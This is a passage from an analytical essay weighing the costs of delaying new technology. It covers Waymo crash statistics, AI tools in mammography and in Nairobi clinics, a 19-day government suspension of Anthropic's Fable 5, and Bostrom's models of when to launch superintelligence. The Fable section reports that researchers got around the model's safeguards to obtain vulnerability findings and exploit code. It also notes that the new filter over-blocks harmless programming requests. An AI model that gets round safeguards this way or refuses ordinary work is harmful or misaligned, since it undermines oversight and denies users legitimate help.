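The 10 percent row corresponds to the RAND model's standard for early release. The hundred cars would need more than 2,300 years of driving to show that they meet it for deaths, and even for injuries they would need 33. A regulator therefore cannot rely on test driving alone to apply this standard.

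A supporter of early release can answer that releasing the cars too early would do limited harm at first, because few people would own them. If the cars were 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers and covered 1 percent of US miles, they would cause about 37 additional deaths a year. That is far fewer than the lives at stake in a 20-year delay, as long as someone notices the problem and corrects it.

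Kalra warned that a public backlash against one crash could halt the industry and lead to "the greatest loss of life over time," and she thought the right moment for release was probably between the two policies. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) say two crashes have since been enough to shut down the self-driving programs at Uber and Cruise, a General Motors company. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a driverless Cruise car dragged a woman in 2023 after another car knocked her into its path.

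### Gradual release as a test

Kalra and Paddock recommended simulations, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in. Waymo's expansion has worked much like a series of pilot studies. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a small service in Austin in 2024. As with the MRAP's concurrent testing, people were using the cars while evidence about them accumulated.

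A small release of self-driving cars can reveal a common fault while causing few deaths. By Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate, human drivers would be involved in about 38 injury crashes in 10 million miles of city driving. Cars twice as dangerous would be involved in about 75, a difference regulators would almost certainly notice. Doubling the national death rate over the same distance would add about 0.13 deaths. The extra crashes would also injure dozens of people, many of them pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to take part in the trial.

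Gradual release works as a test only if companies report how far their cars drive as well as how often they crash. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage and other companies do not, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for them. A company that releases its cars gradually but keeps its mileage secret puts the public at risk without showing regulators how safe the cars are.

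### Waymo's injury record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 |
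| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |

Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers depends partly on an adjustment for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police and raises the human figure accordingly. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of the more serious crashes and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

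IIHS, which insurers fund, independently reached a similar result. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and trivial scrapes from the federal data for 2021 to 2024, leaving 64 driverless Waymo crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Its overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though that figure is based on few crashes.

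These results weaken one of the RAND model's assumptions. Kalra and Groves thought rapid improvement without wide release was implausible, but Waymo came close to it. Its cars passed the 75 percent mark, at least for injuries on city streets, while they covered a tiny fraction of the roughly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. A rule that allowed small pilots but held back mass sales until the cars were 75 percent safer might have led to few additional deaths in Waymo's case. A rule against any driverless service would have been much worse, since it would have prevented Waymo from collecting the evidence.

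### What the critics dispute

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collected the doubts of several independent researchers. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, said he had seen no unbiased analysis and lacked the raw data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that anyone can download the crash reports. The IIHS study, published six months later, largely addresses Liu's complaint about the lack of unbiased analysis, although it still relies on Waymo's own mileage count.

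Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that Waymo's cars are empty for about half their miles in California, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. That would lower the injury count without making the driving safer. But airbags go off in an empty car too, and crashes with airbag deployments are also down 82 percent.

Koopman's point about software is harder to answer. Waymo updates its cars' software frequently, and he suggested that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major change, because miles driven on the old software are weak evidence of how safe the new version is. Waymo now drives about 17 million miles a month, so it would probably take only weeks to notice an update that doubled its injury rate, but a rare and deadly error could go unnoticed for much longer.

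Zipper also argued that cheap, pleasant robotaxis could lead people to travel more by car, so total deaths might not fall even if each mile became safer. Waymo responds that crashes would rise overall only if its service increased total driving by more than 80 percent. That threshold is wrong, because if a Waymo mile carries 18 percent of the risk of a human-driven mile, crashes rise only when more than about 5.6 Waymo miles replace each human-driven mile. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride adds some risk from the first mile.

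### Too few deaths to compare

At the recent national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause 3.4 deaths in 271.3 million miles. With so few expected deaths, one bad crash can change the comparison completely.

By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars that included a stationary Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed him. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and told Zipper that Waymo's death rate was higher than the national average of one death per 80 million miles.

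As The Argument explains, this comparison counts deaths in two different ways. The national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while Raifman's calculation attributes the whole death to the Waymo. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths. The alternative is to count every vehicle's involvement for human drivers too. By The Argument's calculation, they are in a fatal crash once every 56 million miles. The article discloses that its author is married to a Google employee; Google and Waymo have the same parent company.

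On that basis, human drivers would have been in 4.8 fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage through June 2026. Waymo reports three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal, unless it was missing a police report. If the number of fatal crashes is still two, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have that many or fewer about 14 percent of the time by chance. A count of two is consistent with a fleet anywhere from 95 percent less deadly than human drivers to 50 percent more deadly.

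Waymo says it has driven too few miles to analyze deaths separately. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison with human drivers will take about 2 billion miles, which is more than eight years away at the current pace. A very large improvement could be detectable sooner. If Waymo's cars have been in two fatal crashes so far and are in at most one more by about 435 million miles, their fatal-crash rate will be significantly below that of human drivers. Waymo could reach that mileage in the spring of 2027.

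The injury data are a good reason to expect fewer deaths in the meantime. The heart drugs of the 1980s showed the danger of judging a product by a substitute for what matters, but injuries are a much closer substitute for deaths than extra heartbeats were, because the same collisions cause both. Waymo's advantage is also larger for serious crashes than for minor ones. The evidence is weaker for faster roads. Liu noted that the cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

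### The freeway ban

Between April 11 and May 18, 2026, 13 Waymo cars reportedly entered closed or active construction zones on freeways in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver* page. Waymo paused its freeway rides, then later resumed them. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after more cars had driven into work zones and one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety," Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

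Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the five of its 13 areas that had them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars kept running on city streets. The company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, Fortune reported.

Waymo also recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. In late November 2026 Carscoops reported two more recalls, one for a problem Waymo could not yet fix.

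These failures can be dangerous even if they don't appear in the injury statistics. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls such patterns risk hot spots. He imagines a country where self-driving cars cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crosswalk, hit by a car that ran a red light. He argues that the public would reject those cars, and that a lower average death rate should be only one of several requirements. His example is deliberately extreme, and Waymo's record so far suggests that its cars lower the risk to pedestrians. But road workers could be at higher risk even while the average improves, and Waymo can fix the fault that endangers them without taking all its cars off the road.

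### What a month's pause costs

The armored-vehicle formula gives a rough estimate of the lives lost to a pause. Road deaths, d, are about 3,330 a month. If Waymo prevents deaths at the same rate as injuries, e is 82 percent. Waymo had passed 220 million miles by the end of March (Waymo 2026), so it drove about 51 million in the next three months, or 17 million a month. Americans drive about 250 billion miles a month, so coverage is 0.007 percent. Stopping the entire service for a month would therefore lead to about 0.2 more deaths.

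A pause on freeways alone would do less harm. Waymo's safety data does not show what share of its miles are on freeways, but if it is one-fifth, a month's pause would lead to about 0.04 more deaths, and the pause would have to last more than two years to lead to one. Waymo also estimates that its whole service prevents one serious-injury crash every eight days, so at the same one-fifth share, a freeway pause would lead to less than one more such crash a month. These figures are probably too high, because some passengers would take a slower Waymo on city streets instead of riding with a human driver on the freeway.

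If stopping the cars until engineers fix the fault has more than a 4 percent chance of saving one road worker, it saves more lives on average than it loses.

Supporters of faster release can object that the calculation covers only this month's passengers. If the pause delayed the whole spread of self-driving cars by a month, the eventual loss would be a month of their benefit at full scale, or about 2,200 lives if the cars covered 80 percent of US miles. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that delay would mean more expected deaths than the pause causes directly. But if a Waymo killed a road crew, that could set the industry back by much more than a month, as the crashes at Uber and Cruise did to those companies' programs.

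Regulators can reduce the risk of a setback by letting engineers keep working on the problem. California's order bars Waymo from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles" on freeways, according to the official quoted in Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). While passenger service is suspended, engineers could still teach the software to recognize a closed lane, using test cars with a trained driver ready to brake.

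## Medical and economic benefits lost when AI is held back

Waymo publishes enough data to estimate how many deaths a one-month pause would cause. People make much bigger claims about AI in medicine and the wider economy, with much less data. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and that letting people die by preventing AI that could have saved them is "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). He named no disease or product there, so his claim can't be used to estimate d or e.

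Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was more specific a year later, predicting in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. According to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, he also imagined AI helping to prevent or treat nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and to eliminate most cancers. Amodei was not arguing against testing, but a tenfold speed-up would mean that each month without such AI delays progress that would take nine months at the old pace.

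In June 2026 the US government cut off access to Anthropic's two newest models, and a group of security experts wrote that this had "taken the best models away from defenders," according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). There seems to be no published estimate of the damage this did.

It helps to separate AI tools that doctors already use from cures that AI might find one day, because researchers can measure how well an existing tool works, and a few have done so in trials.

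### Breast screening in Sweden

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the evidence for AI that flags suspicious findings during scans and procedures is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy. The largest breast screening trial, MASAI, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, software first rated the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked by the software.

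The researchers mainly wanted to know about interval cancers, which doctors find between screenings or within two years of the last one. These are often more aggressive than those radiologists find at screening. Jessie Gommers, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
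|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers found | 420 | 355 |

The Lancet's news release, reprinted in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), says that AI reduced later cancer diagnoses (interval cancers) by 12 percent. That drop, from 93 without AI to 82 with it, could easily be chance, since the trial's results are consistent with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The trial was designed to test whether AI would raise the rate by more than 20 percent, and it showed that AI did not.

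Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up afterwards in their group. Because the two groups were large and chosen at random, they should have had about the same number of cancers, so most of the additional ones would probably have been found at a later screening or never caused trouble. Finding a cancer a year or two sooner may save a woman's life if it is dangerous, but treating a harmless one hurts her without benefit. The trial counted cancers rather than deaths, so it doesn't directly measure lives saved.

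The AI's effect on radiologists' workload is much clearer. It cut their reading by 44 percent, with about the same rate of false alarms. In a country with too few radiologists, the time saved could shorten waits or let clinics screen more women, which may matter more than the change in accuracy.

The benefit also depends on what the software replaces. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two other large studies. In one, replacing one of two radiologists with AI increased the number of cancers found by about 4 percent, barely distinguishable from no change. In the other, conducted in South Korea, where only one radiologist reads each image, AI support raised detection by 13.8 percent. The review gives a combined figure for all three but advises against using it, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

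### An assistant in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Its AI tool, AI Consult, reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red light. Yellow means a small problem, and red means a serious one that may need prompt action.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and the AI company OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits. Officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, according to OpenAI. The 13 percent figure counts errors by clinicians, many of which do the patient no lasting harm, but someone calculating the cost of delay at that point might have used it for e.

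Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then measured patient outcomes in a randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Over 12 weeks in 2025, the officers saw 9,691 patients enrolled in the trial. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because the patient had died or still had symptoms. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 percent of the other patients.

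After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers nevertheless estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the AI tool. The adjustment matters because they had randomized officers rather than patients, and the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the busiest clinic, officers with AI treated 1,088 patients and those without it treated 401. If patients there were sicker, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjustment was reasonable, but the result is uncertain and could be anything from a 45 percent reduction in the odds to an 8 percent increase.

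The tool clearly improved the officers' records. Expert reviewers were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had used AI. But the tool made no detectable difference to whether patients got the right antibiotics or whether officers diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. In that respect it resembles the heart drugs of the 1980s, though the researchers found no sign that the tool caused harm.

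One reason may be that officers often ignored the advice. The reviewers judged 92 percent of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate or mostly so, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of those cases. The reviewers thought 72 percent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. A newer model with better advice would add little as long as officers ignore it.

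An average can also hide rare but large benefits. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The tool prompted her to check his heart, she heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a defect. Cases like his are too rare to show up in a trial of this size. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

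### A month without the Nairobi tool

The Nairobi results allow a rough estimate of the harm from delay. About 3,900 eligible patients a month came to the 16 clinics. By the researchers' central estimate, the tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, so a month without it would mean about 20 more failures. The uncertainty range is from 51 more failures that month to 4 fewer.

In most of these failures, the patient's symptoms do not clear up. Six patients died during the trial, which corresponds to a little over two deaths a month at the clinics' usual patient numbers. If the tool prevents deaths at the same rate as other failures, a month's delay leads to about half a death on average.

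At the trial's pace, enrolling 139,000 patients at the same clinics would take more than three years. Withholding the tool from everyone for that long would cause about 22 deaths, or 11 if half the patients received it in the trial. That is a lot of harm to accept for certainty about a tool that costs four cents a patient and has shown no safety problem. Penda would do better to keep using it while a larger trial runs.

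Supporters of faster adoption can point out that delay would also affect patients outside Nairobi. If a hundred times as many people used such clinics, a month's delay would cause a hundred times as many deaths. But a trial across all those clinics would also enroll 139,000 patients in less than two weeks. The more people a product could quickly reach, the more harm each month of delay does, but the fewer months researchers need to find out whether it works.

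Software also changes faster than trials do. The Nairobi tool used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced with stronger models by the time the results came out in the summer of 2026. A hospital that demands a full trial of each new version will always be using an old one, but skipping the trials means assuming that each new version is at least as safe as the last. Lång recommends introducing AI cautiously, using tested tools and continuously monitoring the results. That avoids most of the delay, provided someone can stop the tool if the results get worse.

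### From a new model to a cure

A cure takes many more steps to reach people than a software update does. Researchers get access to a new model and use it to find a promising drug. They test the drug in the laboratory and in animals, then in several rounds of trials on people. A regulator reviews the results, which takes the FDA about a year. Then doctors have to start prescribing the drug, which took many years with beta-blockers.

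A month's delay at the start of this process can do harm even though the process is slow. If each step has to wait for the one before, the last step will also finish a month late, however many years the process takes. Fixed schedules do not change the average delay. Suppose a hospital starts new trials once a year. Most discoveries that arrive a month late will still make the same start date, but one in twelve will miss it and wait another year, so the average delay is still a month.

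Other things do shorten the delay. Researchers keep working during a hold, using the previous model. They may also finish the work with a later model that is faster still. A simple formula captures both effects:

delay to the cure = q × t × (v₁ − v₀) / v₂

Here t is the length of the hold. The speed of research is v₀ with the older model, v₁ with the model on hold, and v₂ with whatever model the researchers are using when they finish. The chance that this research, rather than some other obstacle, sets the date of the cure is q. The results below use invented speeds, a 30-day hold, and q at 100 percent.

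| Situation | v₀ | v₁ | v₂ | Delay to the cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The older model cannot do the work at all | 0 | 1 | 1 | 30 days |
| The new model is 20% faster, and researchers finish with it | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5 days |
| The new model is 20% faster, and researchers finish with one that is ten times as fast as the old one | 1 | 1.2 | 10 | 0.6 days |

The last row implies that if AI is about to make biology ten times faster, as Amodei forecasts, researchers will soon make up whatever they lose while a single model is on hold. This is true only if later models arrive on time. If the hold also pushes back every later model by 30 days, the cure comes 27 days late. So how long a hold delays the cure depends heavily on whether a government is delaying one release or AI development in general.

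The value of q is in dispute. Amodei thinks better models will speed up the trials too. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, who had said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, he guessed that trials "will take one year" as AI gets better at designing drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that the biggest barriers to progress are "rarely a lack of intelligence." If she is right, q is low, because a smarter model cannot remove the obstacle that causes the delay.

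Amodei has a point about how many patients a trial needs. A drug with twice the effect needs a trial only about a quarter the size to prove it, and better-designed drugs would fail less often. But even a better AI could not shorten some trials. The Swedish researchers had to follow women for two years because interval cancers take that long to appear.

Drug development takes so long that nobody will soon see the effects of a hold on AI. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a permanent 10 percent cut in funding from the National Institutes of Health, if it fell on early research, would reduce the number of drugs ready for first trials by 4.5 percent. According to Clinical Leader (2026), the full effect would take 12 years to appear. Evidence about a hold in 2026 might therefore not arrive until the late 2030s, and by then too much else will have changed to tell whether its critics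 or its defenders were right.

A short delay can still cause many deaths if the benefit is large enough. If a cure would save 10,000 people a month, delaying it by 0.6 days would mean about 200 more deaths. This is the best version of Andreessen's argument, and the slowness of drug trials does not answer it. But the expected loss is that large only if there is a high chance that some important cure depends on the particular model being held. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected loss is two lives.

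### Lost output and late output

The economic version of the argument needs a similar distinction, because some losses from a late release end soon after it, while others continue for years.

Suppose a new kind of AI will eventually add $10 billion a month to the economy, and businesses adopt it at a steady pace over ten years. If the government holds it back for one month, the loss depends on what businesses do afterwards.

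| After the one-month hold | Total output lost |
|---|---|
| Users catch up as soon as the AI comes out | $42 million |
| Users take six months to catch up | About $290 million |
| Users never catch up, so every stage of adoption comes a month late | $10 billion |

The loss from a one-month delay depends on whether users catch up to where they would have been. If they catch up at once, the economy loses only what the few earliest adopters would have gained in the first month. If they never catch up, the economy runs a month behind for ten years, and the losses add up to one month of the full benefit, as with a late start to MRAP production. If the benefit keeps growing after ten years, the loss keeps growing too.

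Businesses can catch up quickly when the hold affects one model and they have been using its predecessor. They can train staff on the older version and switch when the new one arrives. They are less likely to catch up if they cannot start adopting the model until its release, or if the hold also delays the next model. A pause in all AI development would delay all later gains. Anyone who estimates the cost of a 30-day test by dividing a forecast of AI's eventual benefits by 12 is assuming the $10 billion case.

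At the armored vehicle studies' benchmark of $7.5 million per life, the $42 million loss is equivalent to about 6 lives and the $10 billion loss to about 1,300. A test that prevents a few deaths could be worth a $42 million loss but not a $10 billion one.

### What businesses have gained so far

Forecasts of AI's economic benefits are large. Dujmovic's *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. Its annualized revenue had already passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, up from $47 billion in mid-May. Customers presumably pay because they think they benefit.

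Evidence of what companies gain from AI is weaker. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 percent of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, a share that had not risen. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

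One would expect a gap between coding and releases, because someone still has to decide what to build, check it and get it to customers. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else, a 30 percent rise in releases would mean that coding had taken a little over a third of the time. Speeding up coding further would then help less and less. Drug research has the same problem if AI finds promising molecules faster than hospitals can test them.

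Neither finding proves the large forecasts wrong. Competition can force companies to pass their gains on to customers as lower prices, which would help the economy without raising profits. Slow adoption also means early gains are small even when the eventual gains are large. In the ten-year example, the benefit after one year is a tenth of its final size. But small gains today also mean that a short hold today loses little, unless it delays later gains.

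### Testing before release

The US government now has two ways to hold up a new model. Under an executive order of June 2026, it can ask companies to let its experts test their top models up to 30 days before release. This is officially voluntary, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes it as working like licensing in practice. The government can also restrict a model after its release, as it did with Anthropic's.

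Early access adds 30 days to t only if the model is finished and would otherwise have gone on sale. AI companies run their own safety tests before a release, and government experts can work during the same weeks, in which case t may be zero. Nobody has published figures showing how long models have waited. In 2026 the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, DW reported. A limited release reduces coverage during the delay, but not to zero, and the partners can find faults before everyone else gets the model.

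### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It also gave a small number of trusted organizations the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5, to defend computer networks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

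On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

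The government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos again in late June, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown.

The only published estimate of the effect concerns Anthropic's finances. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) kept its forecast of the company's annual revenue for May 2027 at $93 billion, but lowered the chance that Anthropic would sell shares to the public by late that month from about 88 to 78 percent. The low end of the range for the company's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after the government lifted the order. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier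 than FutureSearch had expected. This suggests that the suspension did little lasting damage to the company, but these figures don't measure what users lost.

Other sources do not supply the missing evidence. Dujmovic points out that the revenue figures for May and July cannot isolate the effect of the 19 days. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar orders could seriously harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), but its warning of "material revenue losses" referred to a separate dispute with the government in February. Legion LegalTech, a California company whose Canadian developers were using Fable, claimed in a lawsuit against the government that the harm was immediate, irreparable and existential, but this is one customer's allegation.

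At $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in about $3.4 billion in 19 days. If Fable had brought in a tenth of that, its revenue would have been $340 million. Fable cost twice as much to use as Anthropic's next best model, Opus, which stayed available. Customers who paid double must have thought the improvement was worth at least the difference in price, so the loss comes to roughly $170 million. The true loss could be several times higher, because some customers would have gained much more than they paid, or lower, because a three-day-old model may not have reached a tenth of revenue so soon.

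On that estimate, the suspension was worthwhile if it reduced the expected damage from cyberattacks by more than $170 million. A 1 percent chance of preventing a $17 billion attack would be enough. Nobody has estimated how many attacks it prevented, and the available evidence suggests that the bypass posed little danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model tested could write the same exploit code. Attackers could have used those models throughout the 19 days. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but government researchers who tested its safeguards agreed that they were very strong.

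The same evidence weakens part of the case against the suspension, because if other models could do everything Fable did in the Amazon report, defenders could use those models too. The loss of Mythos was more serious because, according to Anthropic, it finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. The approved US organizations were without it for two weeks, and some foreign partners for longer. Any attack on a hospital or power grid that Mythos would have helped prevent during that time belongs in L, but there is no public record of one.

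Existing medical tools were unaffected. The Nairobi assistant used an OpenAI model, and the Swedish radiologists used specialized software. For future cures, the earlier formula gives a delay of about three days if Fable made research 20 percent faster and researchers finish the work with it. If they finish with a model that makes research ten times as fast as it was with the old one, the delay is about nine hours. Both results assume q is 100 percent, which is much too high for drug research.

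The suspension continued to have effects after July 1. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also stops more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming and passes them to the older Opus model. The daily loss may be small, but it will continue until Anthropic improves the filter. Earlier testing might have avoided both the bypass and the shutdown, since Anthropic could have trained the filter before the release. The company has since promised the government expanded access to its most advanced models before they go on sale.

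Security experts were more worried about the precedent. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized the letter that nearly 150 security leaders signed against the order. In *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026), he said the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research." If companies respond by building weaker tools for defenders, the loss will continue for years and grow with each new model, which would make it more like the $10 billion case than the $42 million one. Anthropic's decision to restore Mythos and keep working on defensive tools counts against that fear, at least for now.

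## Delaying superintelligence when the harm could be irreversible

The Army recalled WoundStat, Merck stopped selling Vioxx, and Anthropic shut down Fable 5 within days of the government's order. In each case someone could withdraw the product after finding a fault, and most people survived to benefit from the correction. That may not be possible with superintelligence, which many researchers fear could kill everyone if its goals conflicted with human survival. People could still end a false hold, but if a false approval led to extinction, nobody would be left to correct it.

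### Why future lives favor patience

*Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years in technological progress. If humans could one day settle other galaxies, each year of delay gives up a vast number of lives that people could have lived there. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, might therefore conclude that technology should advance as fast as possible. Bostrom answered that a year is a tiny share of a future that could last billions of years, whereas extinction would end all of it. One percent of even a single billion years is 10 million years.

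Delay is still risky on this view, because something else might wipe out humanity in the meantime. Suppose other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove them. Suppose also that launching it today would carry a 5 percent risk, and that safety research cuts this risk by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting then lowers the risk from AI by about 0.5 percentage points and adds 0.1 points of risk from the other dangers. Waiting remains worthwhile for about 16 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1 percent.

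This reasoning gives people who may never exist as much weight as people alive today, and it can justify almost any sacrifice. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million human lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström recalls writing that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking this literally.

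### A test that counts only people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a very different result by counting only the interests of people who already exist. He compares humanity to a heart patient who is considering risky surgery and will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all these deaths, a month's delay would mean about 5 million more deaths. But extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people, so cutting its risk by one percentage point would save as many people, on average, as launching 16 months sooner.

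Bostrom's simplest test compares launching immediately with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (just over 30). Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure aging, so that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by the rate, or about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

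(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1 percent

The limit is lower if the benefits are smaller. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, launching would be better for any risk below 33 percent. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would be 67 percent.

### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of people (1/40) die each year before the launch. This rate is m₀, and the death rate after a successful launch is m₁. P is the chance that launching now would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which research reduces it.

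Another year's wait improves the odds of a safe launch by r × P. But a share m₀ of the population dies during that year, and each of them loses a 1 − P chance of a very long life. Waiting pays as long as

r × P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

The small m₁ at the end accounts for the ordinary year of life that people get while they wait. Rearranging gives the risk at which they should stop waiting, and the length of the wait follows from the starting risk P₀:

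P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

wait = ln(P₀ / P*) / r

If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, r is 0.105 and P*, the risk above which waiting is better than launching, is about 19 percent. Someone who starts with a 20 percent risk should wait eight months, and someone who starts with a 5 percent risk should launch at once.

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
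|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |
| Risk at which to stop waiting (P*) | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

This table gives 31.4 years where Bostrom's gives 14.3. A reader who reran the model pointed out that Bostrom's figure is a misprint.

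Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. If it falls fast, a long wait is unnecessary, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little. The bottom row is more troubling because, when research makes slow progress, launching is optimal under the formula even with a 69 percent chance that everyone dies.

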